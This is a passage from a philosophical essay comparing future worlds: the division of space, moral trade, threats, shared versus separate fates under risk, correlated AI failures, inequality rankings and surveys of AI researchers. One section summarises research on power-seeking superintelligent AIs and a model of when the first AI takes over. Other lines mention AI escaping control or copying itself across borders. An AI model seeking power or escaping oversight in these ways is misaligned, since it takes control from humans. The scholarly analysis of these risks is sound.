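All this matters more if the first division of space lasts. Assadi and MacAskill think it might, because a group that held a star system could probably defend it against a much richer attacker. The attacker would have to cross an enormous distance and hit targets from light years away, while the defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. They are guessing about technology nobody has built, but if they are right, a small difference in initial shares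 could persist for billions of years.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, replies that division could support the all-or-nothing picture if there are very many territories. Some would go well and others badly, and the differences would average out. Suppose each territory independently has a 30 per cent chance of going well:

| Number of territories | Average share that goes well | Typical deviation from the average (percentage points) |
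|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30% | 23 |
| 100 | 30% | 4.6 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 0.46 |
| 1,000,000 | 30% | 0.046 |

With a million territories, the share that went well would almost always be between 29.8 and 30.2 per cent. Every future in which humanity survived until the division would then be about equally good, so survival would again matter most.

A predictable average can still be changed by something that affects every territory, though the commenter is right that improving one territory in a million would do little. If every territory's chance of going well rose from 30 to 31 per cent, the average would rise by one point however many territories there were. The law on digital minds at the time of settlement might have this effect, as might the design of the AI systems that all the settlers took with them. Shared AI systems would also make the territories less independent. If a million territories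 used descendants of the same three models, a flaw in one model could ruin a third of them, and the average would be far less predictable than in the table.

Another commenter defends a weaker version of the all-or-nothing picture, in which most events that could permanently lock in bad values would leave the future less than 10 per cent as good as it might have been, and so would count as existential catastrophes. The commenter accepts that an even division between a good civilisation and a worthless one would be an exception. How much the division of territory matters therefore depends partly on whether a group with bad values would be more likely to take part of space or all of it.

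### Trading with people who disagree

Groups could also trade to improve on whatever division they start with. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares about animal suffering, and her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for it. Even direct opponents can trade if they agree about something else. Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to opposite sides of a gun control campaign. They realise that the donations would cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam instead.

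Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) applies the idea to galaxies, in a future where most people have common-sense moral views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia and let the minority have every other galaxy. Even a small minority might have enough to trade for those galaxies, because the majority would have so little use for them.

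Moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has stopped eating meat, and that he would have kept eating it without the deal. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help with the first. The second is harder, because no contract can establish what someone would otherwise have done. Ord adds that people might start doing wrong in the hope of being paid to stop. He isn't very worried, since people would stop making offers if the offers clearly made things worse.

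Trade between two groups with linear values is less promising. Suppose one group wants pleasure, the other wants freedom, and each has a galaxy. At best, they could fill both galaxies with societies that were almost ideal by both standards, and each group would get about twice what it could have had alone. A hundredfold gain would require a society that was almost ideal by a hundred different standards, and such a society probably isn't possible. Groups that seem alike may have the least to gain. If two groups both want to fill space with worship, but of different gods, no single act of worship will satisfy both.

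A trade also has to be good only by the traders' own standards. Suppose A's government cares only about A, and D's rulers care only about staying in power. If A gives D's rulers a distant star system in return for a promise never to come near A, both sides are satisfied, but a billion people in D still live at −40. Ord recognises that trades can be bad by outsiders' standards, but thinks this is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views take part. That is less reassuring when the traders are regimes, because the people they mistreat may have nothing to trade.

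### Threats

Bargaining also gives people a reason to make threats. If Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his territory. This differs from ordinary trade because, whatever Bob does, the world will be worse by his standards than if he had never met her.

Carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise good future. Suppose groups use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does enough harm to offset the good from 99 units used well. The harm would then cancel out all the good from the other 99 per cent. Someone who gives misery much more weight than happiness could accept even that ratio. Even if nobody carried out a threat, scrupulous groups might lose most of their territory to less scrupulous ones.

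Bob could announce that he will never give in. If Alice believes him, she has little reason to threaten him. But if she has already built a machine that will carry out the threat automatically, his refusal will trigger it. A law against threats would be better, though Forethought doubts that every group would agree to one or that it would last. Forethought has not studied the problem in depth, and little public research exists, partly because writing about threats may encourage them. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence how large the danger is.

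### Goods that everyone values and nobody buys

Some trades need many more than two parties. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, worth 1,000 points to them and nothing to anyone else. Or they can fill it with something worth one point to each of the million, such as flourishing civilisations.

| What people do | Points for each person |
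|---|---|
| Everyone simulates themselves | 1,000 |
| Everyone makes the shared good | 1,000,000 |
| One person simulates themselves and the rest make the shared good | 1,000,999 for that person |

Everyone would be a thousand times better off if they all made the shared good. But whatever the others do, each person gains 999 points by simulating themselves instead, so nobody makes the shared good unless they can coordinate. Forethought calls the shared good a moral public good. Governments fund such goods today through taxes. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would let people fund them through voluntary contracts, but found it surprisingly hard to stop people from leaving the funding to others. Some might alter their own minds to stop valuing the good, so that they had no reason to contribute.

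With only four owners, cooperation would give each of them four points instead of 1,000, so it would not be worth the trouble. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely, under a government that can tax people to pay for what they vote for. It warns against a world of millions of independent states with no such government. The hope for shared goods conflicts with the hope for a multipolar future, because a government that could tax any region against its will could also overrule the people who run that region.

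People might also coordinate within their own region instead of across the world. In another of Forethought's examples, a nationalist values a unit of national benefit at 0.01 points and a unit of the universal good at 0.0001. Cooperating with a billion fellow nationals raises the first value to 10 million points, while cooperating with all ten billion people raises the second to only 1 million, so the nationalist will prefer the national project. If most people reason like this, better coordination could make regions less alike.

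Forethought also considers cooperation without contact. If the universe is vast, it may contain many agents who reason much as we do. Someone who contributes to a shared good then has evidence that the others are contributing too, and can't expect to benefit from the others' contributions without making one. This could motivate even a lone dictator to contribute, but only one who accepts a disputed theory of rational choice, on which the evidence our actions give about what distant strangers do counts as a reason to act.

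Better coordination might change little if people spend a fixed share of their money on moral causes. Many donors today seem to do this, since they rarely give much more when they learn that a charity achieves more than they thought. A goal that many people share can also be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers far too harshly.

### Regions that others find abhorrent

The 99 per cent division works only if neither group minds what the other does with its share. Suppose two groups with linear values each hold half of space, and each loses *k* points for every point's worth of territory that the other holds:

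satisfaction = 0.5 − 0.5*k*

If *k* is 0.1, each group still has 0.45. If *k* is 1, the division is no better for either of them than leaving space empty, and if *k* is 2, both would much rather leave it empty. The group with saturating values gets 0.99 from its 1 per cent of space, but it also loses all of that if *k* is 1, because of what happens in the other 99 per cent.

A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* illustrates this objection with two people. One thinks the natural world is full of horrific suffering, and the other thinks life in an environment managed entirely by AI would be a kind of torture. The author replies that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about the whole universe, so they would gladly give up the Earth for a say over distant galaxies. The author has no good answer for someone who cares only about ending suffering on Earth, but thinks such people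 are rare. Disputes over holy places are more common. Some people would mourn if the Temple in Jerusalem were never rebuilt, and others would mourn if the Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

The objection applies more widely than the author allows. Many people with otherwise modest wants care about slavery and torture in countries they will never visit. They might gladly trade a million galaxies for a quiet life on Earth, but not if they knew the buyer would fill those galaxies with slaves.

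The obvious remedy is to attach conditions to the division. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that any compromise should include measures against extreme misery, even if humans have to give something up for them, because humanity can thrive without such misery and preventing it matters greatly on many moral views. Most groups could accept these measures with little sacrifice if the misery were only a by-product, for instance of carelessly designed digital workers. A regime that stayed in power through cruelty, or wanted cruelty for its own sake, would demand much more in return or refuse.

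Someone would also have to enforce the ban. If star systems are as easy to defend as Assadi and MacAskill suppose, the defensive advantage that keeps a peaceful group's 1 per cent safe would also protect a star system held by D's rulers. Neighbours who discovered what was happening there might be unable to stop it, so they would need to insist on the ban and some means of inspection before the settlers left.

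## One shared fate or many separate ones

Before the settlers leave, nobody can be sure which regions will turn out badly, and the same is true on Earth before very advanced AI arrives. A single regime governing everybody might succeed or fail, and the whole world would share the result. Many separate regimes would probably produce a mixture of successes and failures. Two futures can therefore offer the same welfare on average and differ only in whether people share one fate.

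Suppose ten billion people will each have a quality of life of 80 where things go well and 0 where they go badly. In the shared gamble, a fair coin decides whether all of them live at 80 or all at 0. In the certain division, five billion live at 80 and five billion at 0. The expected total, the probability-weighted average of the possible totals, is 400 billion points in both cases, so on the total view they are equally good.

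The gamble and the certain division are not equally good if value is bounded, so that a world's goodness approaches a ceiling. With the formula *x* / (*x* + 100), where *x* is in billions of points, the gamble has an even chance of scoring 0.889 or 0, so its expected value is 0.444. The certain division scores 0.8, because the first 400 billion points already bring most of the value that 800 billion would.

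But this curve also implies extreme caution. If everyone were certain to live at 9, the world would score 0.474, which is higher than the gamble, even though the gamble gives each person an expected 40. Replacing 100 with 3,000 in the formula makes the gamble about as good as everyone living at 35, which is easier to accept, but the division then leads by only 0.118 to 0.105.

An egalitarian may prefer the gamble, because everyone ends up equally well off whichever way the coin lands, whereas the division leaves five billion people 80 points below the rest.

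### Prospects and outcomes

We can combine risk with a concern for equality in two ways. We can judge by prospects, working out how much welfare each person can expect and then how good that set of expectations is. Or we can judge by outcomes, working out how good each possible world would be and then averaging those values.

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, proved a theorem that explains why the order matters. As Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, presents it, only a weighted sum of people's welfare satisfies both of these conditions:

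1. The value of a risky option is the expected value of its outcomes.
2. If everyone can expect more welfare from one option than from another, it is better.

Anyone who dislikes inequality therefore has to give up one of them, the first if they judge by prospects and the second if they judge by outcomes.

Fleurbaey uses climate change to show what can go wrong when an egalitarian judges futures only by people's prospects. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that everyone has a quality of life of 40, and a change in the climate will raise half the world to 80 and lower the other half to 0. Each half is equally likely to gain. Everyone's expected quality of life is still 40, so the egalitarian has to call the change harmless, despite being certain to regret it later.

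Judging only by outcomes also seems to leave something out. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected to Harsanyi with a case in which only one of two people, Ann and Bob, can have a prize. Giving it to Ann outright and tossing a coin for it both produce one winner and one loser, but the coin toss seems fairer to Bob.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, discuss two explanations of why a lottery can be fair. It may be fair only because it prevents favouritism, or a chance may itself be something that people should share equally. Nobody shows favouritism when a child is born in a failed region, so on the first explanation the lottery of birth makes her situation no fairer. On the second, it makes her situation slightly fairer, though the chance she once had does not improve her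 welfare now.

The two philosophers argue for judging by outcomes with a story about Teresa, who can treat two boys who are going blind. One medicine would leave both with a welfare of 0.8, where 1 is the level with full sight. The other would leave one boy at 1 and the other at 0.65, with equal chances for each, so each boy's expected welfare is 0.825. But Teresa cares about equality, and if she knew which boy would be worse off under the second medicine, she would choose the first, whichever boy it was. They conclude that she should choose the first medicine even without knowing, unless the boys' equal chances make enough difference to fairness.

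This reasoning can't decide between the shared gamble and the certain division. Someone who knew that the coin would land well would choose the gamble, and someone who knew that it would land badly would choose the division. Fleurbaey's earlier paper supplies a different argument:

1. In the shared gamble everyone has the same fate, so the world is like one person taking a risk. The gamble is as good as everyone living at 40, which is what each person can expect.
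2. If inequality is bad, everyone living at 40 is better than half living at 80 and half at 0.
3. The shared gamble is therefore better than the certain division.

Fleurbaey finds the equally distributed equivalent of each possible outcome, then averages those equivalents. With the same function as before, the square root of (welfare + 100), the certain division is worth 37.1. The table adds a third possibility, in which a separate coin toss decides the fate of each half of the world.

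| | Expected total (billions) | Bounded value | Fleurbaey's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one half fails | 400 | 0.8 | 37.1 |
| Each half has its own coin | 400 | 0.622 | 38.5 |
| Both halves fail or neither does | 400 | 0.444 | 40 |

The last two columns give opposite rankings. The first step of the argument is open to doubt, because a cautious person might think an even chance of 80 or 0 is worse than a certain 40. If everyone thought the gamble was only as good as a certain 37, it would lose its advantage.

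The method also has a cost that Fleurbaey calls a serious challenge. Take two equally populous regions:

| | Heads: region 1, region 2 | Tails: region 1, region 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No gamble | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| Region 1 gambles alone | 80.1, 40 | 0.1, 40 |
| Both share a smaller gamble | 59.9, 59.9 | 19.9, 19.9 |

If region 2 makes no difference when only region 1 takes a risk, gambling alone is better than not gambling, because region 1 can expect 40.1. Not gambling is better than the shared gamble, because everyone can expect only 39.9 from the shared gamble. So gambling alone should be better than the shared gamble. But the shared gamble leads to perfect equality with almost the same total whichever way the coin lands, so an egalitarian will prefer its outcome. Egalitarians who judge by outcomes must therefore sometimes let unaffected people influence the ranking, perhaps including people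 who died long ago. Fleurbaey replies that it makes sense to worry about our descendants being worse off than their ancestors.

### Certain losses and catastrophes

The same conflict arises in public safety. Keeney (1980) showed that a preference for sharing risks equitably conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. Stefánsson explains in *Catastrophic Risk* that if two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with a smaller chance of more deaths is defined as more catastrophic. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is therefore more catastrophic than one certain death. Stefánsson notes that the definition can cover other losses. If we count people living at 0, the shared gamble is more catastrophic than the certain division.

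Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors. In one option exactly one doctor dies, and in the other either both die or neither does. The second option is more equal for the doctors but may leave the village without medical care. Fleurbaey suspects that all-or-nothing risks alarm us mainly because of such further effects, especially the danger that one generation's ruin will prevent later generations from existing. By stipulation, the shared gamble has no such effects. In reality, if every region failed at once, no flourishing region would be left to send help or take in refugees.

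Survey evidence on what people prefer is mixed. *Equity and Public Risk* reports that most respondents preferred the certain loss of one unidentified life to independent risks with the same expected loss. But in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich reviewed research on a range of social risks and found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Keeney's proof also assumes that risks are independent. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich say this assumption limits the proof's relevance to real catastrophes.

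### Ten chances or one

Suppose the world has ten regions with a billion people each. Each region has an independent 90 per cent chance of going well, in which case its people live at 80. Otherwise they live at −40, like the people of D. The alternative is a single regime for everyone, with the same 90 per cent chance of going well.

| | Ten independent regions | One regime |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that everyone lives at −40 | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
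| Chance that someone lives at −40 | 65% | 10% |
| Expected number of people at −40 | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Expected total (billions) | 680 | 680 |
| Bounded value, joint aggregation | 0.868 | 0.72 |
| Bounded value, separate aggregation | 0.641 | 0.72 |
| Ceiling on good, no floor on bad | 0.477 | 0.4 |
| Average welfare minus *k* times the average gap | 68 − 19.4*k* | 68 |

The ten regions make universal failure almost impossible, so someone whose greatest fear is losing everything should prefer them. But there is only a 35 per cent chance that none of them turns out like D, so someone who thinks that even one such region ruins a world should prefer the single regime. Telic egalitarians also have a reason to prefer it, because it can't create a gap between regions.

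If what matters is how many people live in misery, neither arrangement is better. The dread of a mixed world therefore depends on the first failed region mattering more than the others. It does under separate aggregation, but that is why a floor on misery was implausible. Without the floor, the ten regions are better again.

### Regions that fail together

These figures change if the regions are not independent. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that all ten use AI with the same fatal flaw, and each region's overall chance of failure is still 10 per cent. The chance that every region fails rises from one in ten billion to about 2 per cent, while the chance that at least one fails drops only from 65 to 58 per cent.

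Adding regions can't remove this danger. If the correlation between any two regions' fates is *r*, the share of regions that goes well varies as much as it would with

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent regions. With a correlation of 0.3, ten regions are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a million are worth only 3.3.

Regions could buy AI from different companies and still have correlated failures. According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), this can happen because different models often have similar designs, overlapping training data and similar training methods. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a test of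 twelve models on 224 programming problems, in which a majority vote of five models improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, found that failures were more correlated between two highly capable models from different companies than between two weaker models from the same company. If that holds elsewhere, the regions with the most advanced AI could have the most closely linked fates, even if each region built its own AI.

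Regions whose AIs make the same mistakes in code or trading would not necessarily all fall into tyranny together. The same flawed medical model could be disastrous where it runs hospitals unsupervised but only annoying where doctors check its advice. Laws, courts and habits of government could therefore keep regions' fates partly independent even when they use the same AI. But these institutions offer less protection if a flaw lets the AI escape human control, and the least if officials everywhere have come to rely on it.

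Failure can also spread from one region to others. A failed region might attack its neighbours, release an engineered disease or lose control of an AI that copies itself across borders. Ten independent regions have a 65 per cent chance of at least one failure. If there were then a 15 per cent chance of failure spreading everywhere, universal ruin would be about as likely as under the single regime.

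### Many AIs and a few allies

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, apply the case for diversification to AI systems in a draft on what they call the polarity problem. Suppose each superintelligent AI that seeks power has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, meaning that its values match humanity's. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 per cent chance of an aligned ruler. If a large population of AIs survives, the law of large numbers implies that about a tenth of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humanity would probably be safer in the second case, because the aligned AIs might protect it as part of a coalition.

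Whether the aligned AIs could protect humanity depends on how many allies it needs. With a hundred independent AIs, the chance that at least five are aligned is 98 per cent, but the chance that at least twenty are is only 0.2 per cent. Many AIs are therefore much safer than one if five allies are enough, but a single AI is safer if humanity needs twenty. These odds assume that the AIs are independent, and a hundred AIs that learned from the same data might all be aligned or all misaligned.

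Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that long wars between AIs could kill humans as bystanders, and that a high enough risk of this could make one AI safer. Their own model also casts doubt on whether several AIs would survive. The first AI takes over if

attack time < rival's lag + defence time

If an attack takes about 6 days, a defence takes 3, and the rival starts 60 days behind, a takeover is almost certain. If an attack takes 30 days and the rival is 15 days behind, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. The philosophers argue provisionally that defence will take longer than attack, partly because research on cybersecurity suggests that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. If it does, the population of AIs in their safety argument may never exist.

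### Races between powers

Human powers may also endanger one another before any of them has such an AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that a country in an AI race may be overtaken, provoke a war or lose control of its AI. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. A state that feared its rival's AI could find its nuclear submarines might also strike first in a crisis, even if the fear was unfounded.

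In Tan's model (*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), the danger does not restrain the racers, while in the model by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026), it can. A simplified game shows how both can be right. Winning is worth 100 points, any race has a 30 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses *D* points, and equally matched rivals are equally likely to win. The table shows one state's expected payoff.

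| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 50 | −0.3*D* |
| State races | 70 − 0.3*D* | 35 − 0.3*D* |

If the rival races, racing is 35 points better however large *D* is, because the state faces the same catastrophe either way. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. It can lead states to deploy AI even when they expect the result to be worse than if nobody had. But if the rival pauses, pausing is better whenever *D* is above 67. Both states could then keep to a pause, but each would have to trust the other.

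Tan studies a race that has already begun, while Roussel and colleagues study the choice between racing and pausing. They disagree about whether a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. If a second racer raised the chance from 30 to 40 per cent, a state with *D* above 300 would do better to pause even if its rival raced. Roussel and colleagues call the situation where both states prefer to pause "Safe Harmony". In another of their scenarios, the leading state pauses out of caution and the weaker one races to overtake it.

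Both models imply that a smaller prize for winning makes restraint easier. If the winner in the table had to share the prize equally, a state that paused while its rival raced would expect 35 − 0.3*D*, the same as if it raced. Sharing would also narrow the gap between regions afterwards. But someone would have to make the winner share, and a state with superintelligent AI might be too strong to compel.

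Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging, and cite polls and experts' warnings. These are indirect evidence of what governments think, and President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that the US government still puts great value on winning. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If ten regions would race and a single regime would not, universal failure would be more likely with ten regions, because that risk alone exceeds the single regime's 10 per cent chance of failing.

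### Learning from other regions

Separate regions could also learn from each other. Suppose each way of governing AI has an independent 50 per cent chance of working. If ten regions each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.9 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single regime that tries only one. The other regions could then copy what worked. A single regime could run local trials, but it would find it hard to test an alternative to itself.

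Copying helps only if a failed region can still recover and its rulers want it to. D's rulers might understand why A flourishes and still refuse to adopt laws that would remove them from power. The people in failed experiments may also never have agreed to take part.

Successful copying would tie the regions' fates together again. If all ten adopted the same system and it had a flaw that took fifty years to appear, every region would have the flaw by the time it was discovered. It might therefore be prudent for a few regions to keep a different system even if it seemed slightly worse, but the people living there would bear its disadvantages for the sake of everyone else's safety.

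## Comparing such worlds without a single number

The four-region world ranks above the uniform one on the total view but below it on some prioritarian scores. Someone who can't choose between these rules may still be able to rank many pairs of worlds, because one world is sometimes better on every rule they take seriously.

### When nobody loses

The least controversial test is the Pareto comparison introduced earlier, by which a world is better if somebody gains and nobody loses. Raising D to zero without making anyone worse off passes this test. Replacing the four-region world with the uniform one doesn't, because four billion people would lose. If even one person in A had to give up one point to raise D to zero, the Pareto comparison could not rank the two worlds.

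We can rank more pairs of worlds if we ignore who holds which position. We line up each population from worst off to best off and compare the two lines position by position. Economists call this rank dominance, and *Better Off or More Apart* (Beach 2022) provides statistical tools for such comparisons. Suppose a billion people in C changed places with the people of D, and everyone then gained one point. The people who moved to D would drop from 20 to −39, so neither world is better by the Pareto comparison. But every position in the line is one point higher, so the new world is better by rank dominance. The uniform world still isn't better by rank dominance, because it is better for the lowest 60 per cent of positions and worse for the highest 40 per cent.

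### Adding up from the worst off

The generalized Lorenz test ranks more pairs by adding the assumption that equality is never bad. We line people up as before, add up the welfare of the worst-off tenth, then the worst-off fifth and so on, and divide each sum by the size of the whole population. One world ranks above another if none of its resulting figures is lower and at least one is higher.

| Worst-off share of people | Four-region world | Everyone at 35 | Everyone at 36 |
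|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −4 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 6 | 21 | 21.6 |
| 80% | 18 | 28 | 28.8 |
| 100% | 36 | 35 | 36 |

Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) explain why economists take such curves seriously. Atkinson had found that comparing incomes by Lorenz curves, which show the share of all income held by the poorest, gives exactly the rankings on which a whole class of welfare functions agree. Shorrocks extended the idea in 1983 to distributions with different totals. Applied to welfare, a world that passes the test is at least as good on every rule that meets three conditions:

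1. Anonymity: it doesn't matter who is at which level.
2. Pareto: a gain that harms nobody is an improvement.
3. Moving a point from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, never makes the world worse.

The total view and the prioritarian sums meet these conditions. With everyone at 35, the uniform world leads until we have counted about 98 per cent of the population, when the four-region world overtakes it. Even this late crossing prevents agreement, because rules that give most weight to the total can favour the four-region world, while rules that give more weight to the worst off can favour the uniform one.

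The uniform world, with everyone at 36, passes, and none of these rules ranks it below the four-region world. We could get from the four-region world to the uniform one only by moving points from better-off people to worse-off people. Each person in A would give up 54 points and each person in B 24, for a total of 156 billion, exactly enough to give each person in C 16 points and each person in D 76. The two worlds are equally good on the total view, and the uniform one is better on any rule that gives even slight priority to the worse off.

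The four-region world, by contrast, can't pass against a world where everyone lives at 35 until life in D rises to at least 35, however happy A becomes. This requirement seems to show proper respect for the people of D, but it is absurd that the four-region world also doesn't pass against a world where all ten billion people live at −39, because they are one point better off than the people of D. The three conditions allow rules that give weight almost exclusively to the worst-off person, and such rules can block nearly any agreement.

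A narrower set of rules leaves fewer pairs of worlds unranked. Under the square-root scores described earlier, with between 50 and 500 points added to welfare, the four-region world is as good as a uniform world at a level between 30.3 and 35.3, depending on the number of points added. Someone who accepts every score in that range, and no other rule, can say that a uniform world above 35.3 is better than the four-region world and that one below 30.3 is worse. They cannot rank the four-region world against uniform worlds between those levels, such as one at 35.

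Some views fall outside the test. On the simplified version of limited aggregation, where a claim counts only if it is at least half as strong as the strongest competing claim, the four-region world beats even a world with everyone at 36. The losses in B and the gains in C are too small to count, which leaves 108 billion points of loss in A against 76 billion points of gain in D. The place average also falls outside the test, because it fails the first condition. The test works per head, so it favours small populations in the same way as the average view. It is therefore best to use it only for worlds with equal populations.

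### What it could mean that neither is better

Someone who compares the four-region world with the uniform world at 35 may conclude that neither is better. One way to test whether they mean that the two are equally good is to imagine raising everyone in the uniform world to 35.1. If the worlds had been equally good, the uniform one would now be better. But someone torn between the misery in D and the happiness in A will probably still be torn, which suggests that they did not consider the worlds equally good.

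Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the small-improvement argument and sets out several ways to explain such cases:

| Explanation | How the two worlds compare |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally good, but we don't know which |
| Incomparability | Nothing positive is true about how they compare |
| Vagueness | It is neither true nor false that one is better |
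| Parity | They are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good |

Chang argues that ignorance can't explain every case in which neither option seems better. A person who tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't taste better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what that person could be ignorant of. But people have less authority over which world is better than over which drink they prefer. Chang's other example is closer to a comparison of worlds. A hiring committee studies two philosophers' work exhaustively and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence for this conclusion and hasn't merely failed to find a winner.

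We invented the welfare levels in the four-region world, so we know them all, and any remaining ignorance must be about ethics. The possibility that we are ignorant about ethics seems to deserve more weight than Chang's examples give it. If the total view is true, the four-region world is better by ten billion points, however torn we feel.

Chang argues that two items can be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. She compares Mozart with a series of sculptors, starting with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad one. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Each later sculptor is slightly better than the last in one respect, and the final one is as good as Michelangelo. If no single small step can turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. If neither is more creative and they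 aren't equally creative, a fourth relation must hold between them, which Chang calls being "on a par".

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, replies that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Removing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but removing thousands does, and small steps might likewise add up to incomparability. Boot thinks the small-improvement argument supports incomparability but gives no reason to add a fourth relation. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, doubts that it establishes even incomparability, since vagueness would produce the same pattern.

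John Broome argued in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997) that such comparisons are vague. As the uniform world rises gradually from −50 to 50, it goes from being worse than the four-region world to being better, with no obvious point at which it becomes better. If there were a middle zone where it was false that either world was better, the zone would presumably have blurred edges. Just above it, "the uniform world is worse" would be false, while "the uniform world is better" would be neither true nor false. But Broome thinks that if one claim is false and its opposite isn't, the opposite must be true. That would leave no blurred edge, so he concludes that it is vague throughout the zone which world is better. The weak point is the step from "not false" to "true", which someone who believes in blurred edges might reject.

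How we should respond depends on which explanation is correct. If we are ignorant, we could find the answer through more moral inquiry. If "better" is vague, we could choose to make it more precise, but there would be nothing further to discover. Parity matters to Chang because she believes that a choice can be justified only between comparable options, and options on a par are comparable.

### How gaps can lead downhill

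The practical argument for a complete ranking, one that compares every pair of worlds, is that an incomplete ranking can permit a series of choices that ends in a worse world. Someone who accepts every square-root score in the range above has no objection to replacing a world where everyone is at 35 with the four-region world, or to later replacing the four-region world with one where everyone is at 31. After these two choices, all ten billion people are four points worse off. If the person relied only on the generalized Lorenz test, two choices could take everyone from 35 to −39.

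A complete and consistent ranking prevents this, as does a policy of never accepting a world worse than one you have already given up. But under that policy, whether a choice is permissible depends on earlier choices. One government could move from the four-region world to everyone at 31, while another with the same two options could not, because it had already given up a world with everyone at 35. The policy is also hard to follow when different people make the two choices. In a multipolar future, one coalition might create the four regions and a rival coalition might merge them two generations later, with neither responsible for the whole sequence.

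The danger is a good reason to settle on a consistent policy, perhaps by picking one rule from the acceptable range and keeping to it. But it doesn't show that the chosen rule is correct, just as drivers can avoid collisions by all keeping to the left even if the left is no better than the right.

### Surveys about one outcome for everyone

Forecasters often lose the differences between places before anyone begins to compare worlds. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in autumn 2023. They told respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then asked how good or bad respondents expected "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run". Respondents divided 100 per cent among five answers:

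- extremely good, with rapid growth in human flourishing as the example;
- on balance good;
- more or less neutral;
- on balance bad;
- extremely bad, with human extinction as the example.

The median respondent gave "extremely bad" a probability of 5 per cent. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add that 64 per cent of respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

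A researcher might be certain that AI will produce the four-region world. If she adds up welfare, she should put 100 per cent on "on balance good", and readers of her answer would not learn that D exists. If she thinks the misery in D cancels out the happiness elsewhere, she should choose "more or less neutral", the same answer as a colleague who expects AI to change very little. If she instead put 20 per cent on "extremely good" for the people of A and 10 per cent on "extremely bad" for the people of D, her answer would look like that of someone who expects a single fate for everyone but doesn't know which. Some of the 64 per cent may have answered this way, though probably most followed the instructions and were uncertain about the outcome.

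The survey's more specific questions don't help her much. Some respondents gave a probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". She should answer zero, because humanity survives and A flourishes. Respondents could also rate their concern about particular scenarios, including one closer to what she expects, in which authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations. 73 per cent thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. But Grace and colleagues point out that a high rating might mean that a scenario is likely, that it is disastrous, or both. A rating also doesn't show how many people would live under such rulers.

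AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, has since published results from a 2024 round as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It still describes the surveys as covering how good or bad the consequences of AI may be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the survey's extinction question for an audience at Harvard, whose median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, so the gap is weak evidence about wider opinion. In public debate people often reduce the future to "p(doom)", which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains as the probability of human extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*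 quotes one such figure, at least 10 per cent, from the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda.

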